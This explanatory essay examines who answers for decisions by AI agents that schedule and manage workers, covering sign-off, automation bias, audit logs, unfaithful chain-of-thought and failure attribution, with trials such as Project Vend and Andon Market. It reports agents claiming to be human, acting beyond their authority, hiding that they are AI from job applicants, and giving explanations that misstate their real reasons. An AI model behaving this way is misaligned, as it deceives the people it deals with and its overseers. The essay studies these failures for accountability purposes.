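Sign-off affects these gaps in different ways. If the depot manager approves a roster that he can't assess, the courier with no shifts has somebody to blame, perhaps unfairly, but she still has no explanation. Having to sign might make the manager demand better information, which would strengthen active responsibility. It could also weaken active responsibility if head office decides that mistakes are now the manager's problem.

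Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also answer the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who compared AI to bridges. A bridge may collapse even though everyone involved took reasonable precautions, and society accepts this. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that nobody has settled what reasonable precautions are for AI. RTS 6 now gives trading firms a long list of them, but companies that schedule couriers have nothing as detailed.

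Other philosophers disagree with Matthias about whether responsibility gaps exist or how bad they are. Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* denies that technology creates them. John Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* accepts that some exist but argues that people should sometimes welcome them, because a machine can relieve a person of a choice with no good answer. A depot manager who has to take shifts away from ten couriers might agree, but the couriers might want a person to have struggled with the decision.

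*Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* examines the proposal most relevant to sign-off, that a person could become responsible for harm caused by AI just by saying so. A signature on a roster looks like a statement of that kind. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that the person who puts an agent to work is answerable for what it does, even if she is not at fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions beforehand. On this view, someone at head office would owe the courier an explanation whether or not the depot manager had signed anything.

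An organization can decide who has to explain a mistake and fix it without deciding who deserves blame. But it would be dishonest to give that responsibility to someone who knows nothing about the decision and has no power to change it.

### The wrong person, or nobody

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, compared the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. She was concerned that people would blame the nearest human for a system that person barely controlled, which would protect the technology and the company behind it.

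One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, and the autopilot switched off. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, suddenly had to take over with unreliable speed readings. They made serious mistakes, but the automation had also left them badly prepared to fly without it.

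A later case is harder to judge. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, but not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. US accident investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at a phone, but they also criticized Uber for doing too little to keep its safety drivers paying attention. Vasquez deserved some of the blame, but Uber had designed a job that people are known to do badly.

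In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the former financial analyst Dan Davies described cases in which nobody gets the blame for a decision. He called an arrangement an "accountability sink" if the people affected by a decision can't reach anyone able to change it. In one of his examples, from 1999, airline staff at Amsterdam's airport shredded 440 squirrels that had arrived without the right papers. The staff were following a policy, and the people who had written it were not there to see the squirrels. Davies argued that people can be accountable for a decision only to the extent that they can change it.

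A badly designed sign-off can let a manager deny responsibility for a decision and also let the organization blame him for it. When a courier complains about her roster, the depot manager may tell her that the system wrote it and that he can't change it. If an employment court later asks who approved the roster, head office can produce the manager's signature.

### Three labels on the same documents

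Elish described organizations that shift blame from a machine to a person. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) found some evidence of reviewers shifting it the other way. The study examined whether managers check work differently when their company treats an AI agent as an employee, with a name, a job description and a place on the organization chart.

The researchers surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, and 23% said that their organization listed AI agents on its organization or workflow charts. About a week later, 857 of the managers took part in an experiment, and the analysis covers the 813 who passed an attention check. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents to which the researchers had added errors. All the HR managers got the same job descriptions, and all the finance managers got the same budgets, but the researchers randomly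 varied what the documents said about their author. Some managers read that they themselves had used an AI tool to write the drafts. Others read that the author was an employee who reported to them, either an AI employee called ALEX-3 or a human employee called Alex.

On average, calling the AI an employee instead of a tool had no statistically significant effect on how accurately managers reviewed the documents, whether they asked for another review, or whom they held accountable. Effects appeared only among managers whose firms already listed AI agents on their organizational charts.

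| Managers in firms with AI agents on a chart | "AI tool" | "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score, from 0 to 1 | 0.44 | about 0.37 |
| Share of errors caught | 37% | about 30% |
| Asked for another review | 50% | about 72% |
| Responsibility they assigned to themselves | 51% | about 42% |
| Responsibility they assigned to the AI system | 19% | about 27% |

Wiles and colleagues summarize these results as a 16% fall in error catching and a 44% rise in requests for further review. The 16% is the fall in the accuracy score, which also reflects how often managers flagged something correct. The share of errors caught fell slightly more, by about 19%. These figures come from a draft dated March 2026. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, which covers the version published that July, also gives 16% and reports that the label barely mattered to most managers.

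Boston Consulting Group, where several of the researchers work, summarizes *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) as reporting that managers in a study of more than 1,200 people identified 18% fewer errors, without mentioning that this happened only in a subgroup. If 23% of the managers in the experiment worked at such firms, the subgroup had about 60 people for each label.

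A result from a small subgroup can easily be a fluke when the average effect is close to zero. Wiles and colleagues checked managers who used AI daily, worked in technology or belonged to large firms, and found that none of these groups responded in the same way. That makes it less likely that the organization chart stands in for one of those characteristics. But the researchers assigned only the labels at random, so they can't show that putting agents on a chart made managers more susceptible. The evidence that the label had a different effect in firms with agents on their charts is strongest for requests for review. The difference is also statistically significant for accuracy, but not for responsibility.

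Some of the extra requests for review may have been reasonable. Managers who asked for a review gained lottery tickets if they had caught fewer than half the errors and lost tickets if they had caught more, so asking was the right choice for someone who had caught 30%. In this subgroup, the "AI employee" label brought managers' requests more closely into line with their performance. But Emma Wiles, who led the study, told HCAMag that these managers were "kicking it down the road" because they felt the work was already not their job. Both explanations could be true. A second review is useful if the reviewer checks carefully, but that person may see ALEX-3's name and assume that someone else is responsible.

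In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass quotes an interview with a manager who described an agent called Kevin. When something goes wrong, people at the company ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" But Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2026) that "some human person has to be responsible for that process". Wiles recommends that every agent have a human owner who answers for its mistakes.

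The most broadly relevant result is that managers who thought they had used an ordinary AI tool, with no employee label, caught only 41% of the errors. They were experienced, the kinds of document were familiar to them, and they knew that their task was to review them. They had only about four minutes per document, but many people who sign off on software's decisions have much less.

### Why reviewers stop looking

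Reviewers can miss mistakes because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. In a 1999 experiment with a simulated flight task, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some participants a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Participants without the aid did better than those with it, who missed events that the aid did not flag and followed its wrong advice even when other instruments, which they knew to be fully reliable, contradicted it.

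AI agents give reviewers more to read and more requests to approve. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep getting requests for permission stop paying attention to what they are permitting. An agent may also produce plans, messages and records of its actions faster than anyone can read them, so reviewers take shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for example, may assume that code is correct because it passed some automatic tests, or that an agent will follow its plan, even though it may write a sensible plan and then do something else.

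Mitchell and colleagues also expect reviewers to get worse over time. They draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an irony of automation in 1983: the more a system does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. A depot manager who has written rosters for ten years can probably spot an impossible route, but his successor may never have written a roster. Mitchell and colleagues base this argument on earlier research, much of it about other kinds of automation, and they don't measure how quickly reviewers of agents lose their skills.

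Reviewers may also check less for rational reasons. *Delegation and Verification under AI* models workers who weigh the effort of checking against their own gain from it, and finds that small differences in skill can lead to very different behaviour. As an invented example, suppose that 2% of decisions are wrong, that the effort of checking one is worth £1 to a reviewer, and that she loses £110 for every mistake she lets through. A reviewer who can spot 41% of mistakes saves about 90p per check on average, so checking isn't worth her effort. A reviewer who can spot 50% saves £1.10, so she should check everything. The company would see the first as careless and the second as careful, although their abilities are quite similar.

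In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green examined 41 policies and found that they gave people oversight duties that the evidence suggested they couldn't perform. He thought these policies could do more harm than good. Agencies could adopt flawed software more easily because a person was supposed to catch its mistakes, and agencies and suppliers could then blame that person. Green wanted agencies to show beforehand that an algorithm suited the task and that the proposed oversight worked. The public could then review the case for using the algorithm.

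Companies rarely have to make such a case to the public, but they could meet the second half of Green's test fairly easily. Wiles and colleagues tested how well managers reviewed documents by inserting errors and counting how many the managers found. A company could occasionally test its own reviewers this way, as long as it removed the false decisions before they affected anyone.

### Three mistakes out of forty

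Even a good reviewer can stop only the mistakes she sees. Suppose software makes 2,000 decisions a day and 40 of them (2%) are wrong. One reviewer who spends 90 seconds on each decision can check 320 in an eight-hour day. If she picks them at random, she will see about six of the 40 mistakes. If she catches 41% of those, as the managers did with the "AI tool" label, she will stop about three, and the other 37 will take effect.

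The 41% is only a rough guide, because finding errors in a budget differs from judging a route or a shift. The table shows how many of the 40 mistakes she would stop at other detection rates. It also shows what happens if the company sends her the decisions most likely to be wrong, or hires enough people to review everything at the same speed.

| Decisions reviewed | Mistakes among them | Stopped if reviewers catch 30% | 41% | 90% |
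|---|---|---|---|---|
| 320 at random | 6.4 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 320 that include half the mistakes | 20 | 6 | 8 | 18 |
| 320 that include three-quarters of the mistakes | 30 | 9 | 12 | 27 |
| All 2,000, with more than six reviewers | 40 | 12 | 16 | 36 |

Choosing the right decisions to review helps more than reviewing them better. A reviewer who caught 90% of the mistakes in a random selection would stop only six. An ordinary reviewer would stop twelve if the 320 decisions he reviewed included three-quarters of all the mistakes. In the depot, the software could send the manager every roster that cuts a courier's hours sharply. But he should also review some rosters at random, because otherwise nobody will find out what kinds of mistake the software's selection misses.

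The company could instead tell its one reviewer to approve all 2,000 decisions, which would leave her 14 seconds for each. If she caught a tenth of the mistakes at that speed, she would stop four, one more than if she read 320 decisions properly. Her name would also be on the 36 she missed. This may suit a company that mainly wants a signature on everything, and it is close to what Elish warned about.

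Reviewers also reject correct decisions. About 314 of the 320 random decisions are correct, and if the reviewer rejects 2% of those, she makes about six new mistakes while fixing three. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. An unnecessary second look at a route might waste a few minutes, while a missed mistake might send a driver to a closed bridge.

Better software makes the reviewer's job harder to justify. If only 0.2% of decisions were wrong, she would stop one mistake about every four days, after reading more than 1,200 decisions. Few people could stay alert under those conditions. The company would still have about four mistakes a day, nearly all of which would get past her, so it would have to rely on complaints, limits and later corrections.

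### When a signature is worth having

These numbers change greatly when decisions are few, serious and slow. Suppose a company's software recommends ending four couriers' contracts in a week. A manager could review all four in a day, spending two hours on each, which is enough time to read the delivery records, phone the courier and learn that a road had been closed. He would see every mistake rather than a sixth of them, and would be much more likely to recognize each one. These mistakes are also worth catching before they take effect, since a courier who wins an appeal two months later may already have fallen behind on her rent.

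An approval like this matters to the courier even when the software was right. Somebody has considered her case, and she can ask that person for reasons. But the manager needs information from outside the system, which Uber's reviewers in Kraków lacked because they never heard the drivers' side. He also needs to be able to refuse without getting into trouble. If he has to justify every refusal to head office but never an approval, he will probably approve most of what he sees.

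Payments are another natural place for sign-off. Wiles and colleagues describe an imaginary finance agent that reads invoices, matches them to orders and asks for missing documents, but can't release money until a manager approves. This works well for a few large payments. With 500 small ones a day, the manager would soon be approving them without checking, so it would be better to require approval only for large payments or those to suppliers whose bank details have changed.

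People can also approve an agent's instructions instead of its individual decisions. Baum and colleagues give the example of an agent that handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour for the leader of a research group. If she had to approve each reply, she would lose most of the benefit of the agent. They propose that she set its purposes and limits in advance and specify when it must ask her. Afterwards she would inspect what it did and revise the instructions. If she can't properly inspect what it does, they think she should not use it for high-risk work.

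In the depot, this would mean a named person at head office approves the agent's instructions and any change to the lateness rule, as senior managers at some trading firms do for algorithms. Each of those decisions affects all 60 couriers, but they are rare, so there is time to test a rule on last month's rosters and see who would have lost shifts. The person who approved the lateness rule could tell the courier why it exists and whether anyone considered road closures. To explain why the agent applied it to her that Sunday, they would also need a record of what the agent had read and done.

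## What must be recorded to reconstruct an agent's decision?

Someone reconstructing a decision may need to know what the system did, what information and instructions it had, who gave it the authority to act, and why it chose as it did. Most software records its actions reasonably well. A log might show that the system gave the courier's Monday shift to a colleague at 18:42 on Sunday, but not whether it had read a complaint about her or whether anyone had allowed it to move shifts. The available evidence depends on what kind of software runs the depot.

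| Question | Fixed rule | Optimizer | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did it do? | The roster before and after | The roster before and after | The roster before and after, every message it sent and every tool it used |
| With what information and instructions? | The rule and her delivery record | The program version, its aim and that Sunday's data | The model version, its instructions and everything it read, in order |
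| On whose authority? | Whoever approved the rule | Whoever approved the aim and the limits | Whoever put the agent to work, and the permissions it had at that moment |
| Why? | The rule is the reason | A rerun with one input changed | Its stated reasons, which may be wrong, and many reruns |

The systems differ most on the last question. An optimizer can't give a reason in a sentence, but an auditor can remove the courier's late deliveries from the data, run the program again and see whether she keeps her shifts. An agent may act differently when it gets the same inputs twice, so a single rerun proves little. The agent can also produce a fluent explanation on request, and an auditor may be tempted to accept it without testing it.

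### One shift, field by field

Suppose head office lets the depot's agent move single shifts without approval, and on Sunday evening the agent takes away the courier's Monday shift. A useful record might look like this.

| Field | Entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity and version | The depot's roster agent, model version 5.1, instructions version 14 | Which system acted, and on what instructions |
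| Delegating person | The head of scheduling, who allowed the agent to move single shifts until 31 December | Authority |
| Inputs | Her delivery record, with four late parcels in 14 days; a customer's complaint from 17:55; Monday's parcel forecast; a list of available couriers | Information |
| Policy in force | Lateness rule, version 6: couriers with more than three late deliveries in a fortnight get lower priority | Instructions, and a standard for judging the decision |
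| Alternatives | Leave the shift with her, or give it to either of two available couriers | Why, in part |
| Action | Moved Monday 08:00–13:00 from courier 17 to courier 31 at 18:42; sent courier 17 a message at 18:43 | What the agent did |
| Approval | None, because head office requires none for a single shift | Authority |
| Appeal | Courier 17 objected at 19:20; the depot manager confirmed a road closure and restored the shift at 20:05 | Who corrected the decision, and on what grounds |

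The inputs should be a copy of what the agent received, including any mistakes. Here the four late deliveries were real, but the agent had no information about the closed road, which is probably the most useful fact in the record. The policy needs a version number because head office may have changed the rule by the time a court asks about it. An auditor also learns more from "None" under approval than from an empty box, which could mean that somebody forgot to ask.

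The alternatives the agent considered are harder to record accurately. If the agent lists them itself, it may add options afterwards that played no part in its choice. The list of available couriers comes from the roster system, so it at least shows which options existed.

The depot's record should also include how many hours the courier has already lost that week. Without that total, the record would look proper even if the agent had made four more such changes that evening and left the courier with no shifts that week, because each change would have moved only one shift and needed no approval. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) warn in *Who Governs the Machine?* that individually authorized steps can add up to a result that nobody approved. European regulators expect trading firms to check running totals for a similar reason.

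### Whose name is on the action

An agent often has no identity of its own. Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, interviewed ten specialists at companies that were adopting agents quickly, and found that agents usually run with the access rights of whoever created them. If a regional manager set up the roster agent under her own login, the log may show that she moved the shift at 18:42, when in fact the agent did. Sharing an agent can also give other people its creator's access. A healthcare specialist described a colleague with access to patient records who creates an agent and shares it, which lets people without that access reach the records.

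Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells software for governing AI, so they have a commercial interest in finding that companies need it. Their main recommendation is still sensible and takes little work. A company should keep a list of its agents, with each agent's owner, the tools it can use and the permissions it needs. The record of a decision can then name the agent and the delegating person separately.

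Delegation is harder to trace when agents pass work to one another. The roster agent might ask a second agent to find a replacement courier, and that agent might contact a third. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe a model in which the company records each handover as a separate relationship that others can verify cryptographically. This works best when one company runs all the agents. In a report for the Australian government, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues point out that a company can no longer oversee the whole system once its agents deal with those of other organizations. They list standards for agent identity among the things still missing. If the depot's agent borrowed a courier from a subcontractor's agent, each company would hold only part of the record.

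### A log that nobody can quietly edit

Prosecutors alleged that an employee at Two Sigma altered models' settings again to hide his earlier changes. A tamper-evident log makes that kind of concealment much harder. Each entry contains a hash of the entry before it. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of text, and it changes completely if anyone alters a single character. If someone edits Sunday's entry on Wednesday, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry.

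A person who controls the whole log could hide a change by recalculating every later hash. The company can prevent this by sending the latest hash every evening to an outsider, such as an auditor or the couriers' union. The outsider learns nothing about the couriers from the hash, but can use it later to check that the log hasn't been altered.

The method can't show that an entry was true or complete when it was written. An agent that writes its own log could leave out the complaint, and the hashes would still match. Separate software should therefore copy everything that passes between the agent, the model and its tools, and the agent should not have permission to change the copy.

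### Stated reasons are claims to test

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. The specialists Elsayed and Jones interviewed wanted to keep this text and considered it a "gold-mine" for debugging because it showed the steps behind a decision. However, the chain of thought may not accurately show how the model reached its decision.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which researchers knew what had influenced a model and checked whether its reasoning mentioned it. In one, the example multiple-choice questions in the prompt all had the right answer in the same position. Models often picked that position for a new question even when it was wrong, and their explanations never mentioned the pattern. In another, the prompt contained a suggested answer. The models usually adopted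 it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Models can also give false accounts of how they do simple arithmetic. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a memorized table of approximate sums, but when asked, it described carrying digits as taught in school.

These are older models, and Barez and colleagues acknowledge a criticism that tests with planted hints can overstate the problem. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews research showing that reasoning also tends to be more faithful when a model needs it to get the answer. An agent probably can't write a roster for 60 couriers without working it out in text, but it could easily take a shift from one courier after a complaint and give a plausible reason afterwards.

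Researchers disagree about how useful explanations are overall. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations help others predict what the models will do in similar cases. About 7% of explanations from the most capable models misled every model that used them to make a prediction, compared with about 15% from small models. One of the misleading explanations is worrying for anyone who delegates work. GPT-5.2 had to choose between doing nothing, which would kill four men, and acting, which would kill four women. It did nothing, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it acted, again choosing the option that killed the men.

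In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) got a less encouraging result. They looked for odd behaviour in ordinary use, asked two models to explain their own behaviour, and gave the explanations to other models that had to predict what would change it. The explanations didn't improve the predictions, and neither did three tools that read a model's internal activity. They suggest that the more positive study may differ because it used neatly structured decisions, whereas theirs used long, messy conversations. A depot's agent, which deals with complaints and couriers' messages, looks more like the messy case.

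Their own method is more promising for an auditor. They change one thing in the model's input, run the model about 30 times and count how often the behaviour still occurs. In one case, a model had invented a file name when calling a tool because an instruction to reply with "no other text" kept it from saying that the file was missing. Without that instruction, it reported the problem. A full investigation of one behaviour, with 5 to 15 such experiments, cost $1 to $2.

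In the depot, an auditor could run the Sunday decision 30 times with the customer's complaint and 30 times without it. If the courier lost her shift in 26 of the runs with the complaint and 2 of the runs without it, the complaint mattered, whatever reason the agent gave. If she lost it in 26 and 25 runs, something else was the cause. The auditor could also change the courier's name or sex, which might reveal discrimination that no agent would give as its reason. The reruns need the exact inputs, instructions and model version, and a copy of the roster system that the agent can change without affecting anyone. The results show what the agent tends to do in that situation, which is not quite the same as what caused it to act that Sunday.

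The agent's reasons are still worth recording, because an auditor can compare them with its actions. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had agents play poker in a simulator that could calculate a correct move for every decision. In about a third of the interpretable errors by one model, Claude Haiku, the model judged the situation correctly but then contradicted a rule it had just restated. Telling it to apply the rule mechanically cut such errors from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. If the roster agent writes that it ranks couriers only by lateness and then picks one with more late deliveries than another, the depot can identify the fault from the record, but not its cause.

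### Which agent made the mistake?

Reconstruction is harder when several agents share the work, because an early mistake may go unnoticed until much later. In a case from *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a group of agents misidentified the region where a company sold the most infant formula. One model attributed the failure to an error in running code at step 6, but the actual cause was that an agent had downloaded a file with the wrong date at step 2. Only evidence at step 11 revealed this mistake.

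Research on finding such steps automatically started with *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The paper introduced Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs, and defined the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. Three experts needed 84 hours to label the runs, or about 27 minutes per run, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The best language-model method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for identifying the step was right 14.2% of the time. On the longest logs, with around 100 steps, accuracy on the step fell almost to zero.

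AgenTracer addressed the shortage of labelled examples by replaying failed runs, correcting one action at a time until the run succeeded, and by introducing an error into single actions in successful runs. A small model trained on more than 2,000 of these cases identified the step that caused the failure in about 21% of the longer Who&When logs, slightly more than much larger models did at the time.

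Results improved considerably in 2026. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply asked recent models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 to find the error. The best scores were 52% on short logs and 39% on long ones. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a model map which earlier steps each step took information from, then trace how a suspected error spread. This method identified the right agent in 72.3% of the Who&When runs and the right step in 52.7%.

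The same method found the right step in 80.3% of 300 runs from a newer dataset, Who&When Pro. *ReCast* (2026) reports that this dataset was built by inserting a known error into successful runs and keeping only the runs that then failed. Every run therefore has a definite answer, but the task also seems easier, since a model that was simply shown the whole log scored about 70%. The lower figure is probably a better guide to ordinary failures. That accuracy is high enough to help an investigator choose where to look first, but far too low for deciding who is liable for a mistake.

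What a company records affects these results. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared logs of only what agents wrote with logs that also included what each agent had received and how the system was set up. The fuller logs raised accuracy in identifying the responsible step from 17% to 30%, and the responsible agent from 54% to 66%. Being able to rerun the system raised accuracy on the step to 33%. Inputs made slightly more difference than the description of the system, so a company that keeps only its agents' outputs loses some of its most useful evidence.

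Investigators can disagree about which agent caused a failure even when the logs are complete. Chen and colleagues blame a checking agent if it should have caught an earlier mistake and didn't, whereas another investigator might blame the agent that made the mistake. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently labelled 289 runs and disagreed about the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. One might think an agent should have searched the web first, while another thought it reasonable to start by writing code. Some apparently poor performance by models may therefore be reasonable disagreement. This is also Thompson's problem of many hands, since blame depends on what each agent was supposed to do. A company can settle part of that in advance by recording what each agent has to check.

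All these datasets contain only failed tasks, usually wrong answers to factual questions. A roster that covers every parcel but treats one courier badly would count as a success until she complained.

### New York City's required audits

Records are of limited use if no outsider examines them. New York City has tried to make employers arrange outside audits through Local Law 144, which it has enforced since July 2023. The law covers software that scores or ranks candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias within the year before using it, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool in advance. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 30% of women and 40% of men, for example, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.75. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio.

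For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, where they found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers couldn't say how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because it applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer that thinks a recruiter has the final say may publish nothing, and an outsider can't tell it from one that ignores the law. Uber made a similar argument about its reviewers in Kraków.

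New York's state comptroller audited the city's enforcement and published the results in December 2025. The city department in charge had reviewed 32 companies and found one that had not complied. The auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. The department relied mostly on complaints but had received only two, and three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about these tools to the city's hotline never reached the department. Candidates are also unlikely to complain about software if they haven't been told that the employer uses it.

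The law was weak because the companies it covered decided whether it applied to them, and hardly anyone checked. A better law might require every employer above a certain size to declare which tools it uses, including those it considers exempt. A candidate could not learn why she was rejected from even a thorough bias audit, because the audit compares groups. A depot would need both group comparisons and records of individual decisions, because a record of one shift can't show that women lose more shifts than men.

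### The costs of keeping records

A complete record of an agent's inputs also contains personal details about the people it deals with. The depot's agent reads couriers' messages, which may mention an illness or a quarrel with a manager. A French court has faulted Amazon for keeping warehouse workers' data longer than it could justify. The depot could keep full inputs until the time for an appeal runs out, then keep only those for disputed decisions and a small random sample. It should also stop the agent from reading messages it doesn't need, which would protect couriers better than deleting the messages later.

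Trade secrets are a weaker objection to recording than to disclosure. The agent's instructions may reveal how much the company wants to cut overtime, or what it promised a large customer. The company can still record them and show them only to a regulator or court, as the EU's Court of Justice allows for automated credit checks. The model is harder to preserve because it usually belongs to a supplier. If the supplier withdraws the version that made the decision, an auditor cannot rerun the decision, even with every input recorded. The depot's contract should therefore require the supplier to keep old versions available for at least as long as a courier can appeal.

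Storing records costs little, but reading them takes time. If the agent moved 200 shifts a week and an investigator spent 27 minutes on each, as the experts did on failed runs, she would need about 90 hours a week. In a survey of 370 executives by Elsayed and Jones, 76% rated transparent audit trails as critical or highly critical for trusting agents, but that doesn't mean anyone at their companies reads them. The depot could have someone read the records behind every appeal and every large cut in a courier's hours, plus a few others picked at random. Software can check the rest for missing fields, expired permissions and running totals that exceed a limit. A courier who appeals should get the part of the record that concerns her without having to ask, since she is the most likely to notice that the road closure is missing.

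## What has happened when AI agents managed staff or worked as whole teams?

Companies have begun to test real versions of the depot's roster agent, though only in small businesses and under close supervision. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that studies how AI agents behave when running businesses, set up the best-known trials. Its early agents used tools well but planned poorly and put pleasing customers ahead of making money. One offered a customer credits that amounted to a loan on terrible terms. None made a meaningful profit, although staff regularly stepped in, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025).

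### Two agents in Anthropic's lunchroom

One of these early trials was a small shop in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. An agent called Claudius found products, set prices and made sales, while people delivered the goods and stacked the shelves. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes poor results in the first phase. Employees persuaded Claudius to sell tungsten cubes far below cost, and at one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

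In the second phase, Claudius ran on newer models and had better tools, including an inventory system that always showed what it had paid for each item. It still had no way to make payments, so it had to check with a person before every purchase. The business now rarely had a week with a loss, and it expanded to New York and London.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a chief executive, a second agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and ruled on requests to treat customers leniently. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Seymour Cash approved these requests about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, both of which lost revenue. On some nights, the two agents exchanged messages for hours about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic thinks the shop may have started to make money in spite of Seymour Cash. The agent ran on the same model as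 Claudius and shared many of its blind spots.

An engineer asked for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also tried to hire an employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the wage was below California's legal minimum. Both times, a person happened to object. European regulators want whoever monitors a trader to be independent of the trading desk, and a second copy of the same model isn't independent of the first in any useful sense.

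A routine procedure helped Claudius more than its boss did. Before quoting a price or delivery date, Claudius had to check both with its research tools. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but they were more realistic.

### A boutique and a café

Andon Labs gave its next agent, Luna, much more freedom. Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco that sells books, candles, prints and games, opened on 1 April 2026. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. It runs the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line.

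Unlike Claudius, Luna can spend money without asking anyone first. *On Running a Real Business*, a post Luna wrote 13 days after the opening, describes dozens of decisions a day, most made without human input. That week Luna had approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, deals with local artists and changes to the staff schedule. It turned to people it calls "the Board" when a tool broke or it was unsure about strategy.

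The post was a reply to readers of the website Hacker News, one of whom had asked for logs separating human decisions from Luna's. It contained a few examples instead, along with an assurance that Luna owned the outcomes: "If this store fails, it's my failure". That assurance means very little by Bovens's definition, because Luna can't suffer any consequences. The rent is $7,500 a month, or $270,000 over three years, according to The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?*. Andon signed for that amount, which is far more than Luna's whole budget.

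Andon also employs the shop's workers, who have contracts, guaranteed pay and full legal protection (Fortune, 2026). Andon says it chose this arrangement so that nobody's livelihood would depend on an AI's judgement alone.

Luna advertised the jobs on Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after a single call of 5 to 15 minutes. It turned down computer science students because they lacked retail experience. It sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. Luna said that mentioning this in the advertisement would "confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". According to a summary of Andon Labs' *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, Luna didn't disclose that it was an AI when it judged that doing so would hurt its chances of hiring someone.

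This is probably the most worrying conduct in the trial, since applicants can't object to an AI interviewer if they don't know they are talking to one. Luna had an ordinary commercial motive, which plenty of other agents with a target to meet will share. The fault is also one of the easier ones to fix, because the company itself can put a notice in every advertisement and play a recorded message at the start of each call, so that disclosure isn't left to the agent.

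As a manager, Luna was lenient and disorganized. It granted days off even when this meant closing the shop, and it offered to lend an employee money. The Hustle also reports that Luna nearly broke labor laws. The day after the opening, it lost the staff schedule and emailed every employee asking if someone could come in. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the other 999 on sale.

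The shop's staff could not make a sale without Luna. In June, John Torous and Jill Noorily, who work in digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess, a hospital in Boston, tried to buy something while Luna was offline. Customers order by picking up a blue telephone and talking to Luna. The employee in the shop could not take cash or a card because nobody had authorized staff to accept payment. Torous and Noorily then spent about two weeks emailing Luna, which sometimes didn't reply and sent payment links that failed. The mugs they finally received were broken. Amazon's warehouse managers could at least ignore a staffing plan they thought was wrong, but this employee could not complete the sale themselves.

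The shop has not made a profit. LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026), a newsletter, reports a balance of $61,186 after five months, down about $38,800. The Hustle reports a loss of $62,000, probably because it mistook the remaining balance for the loss. Five months' rent would be $37,500, so if Luna's account pays it, the shop came fairly close to covering its other costs. Many new boutiques with human managers also lose money in their first months.

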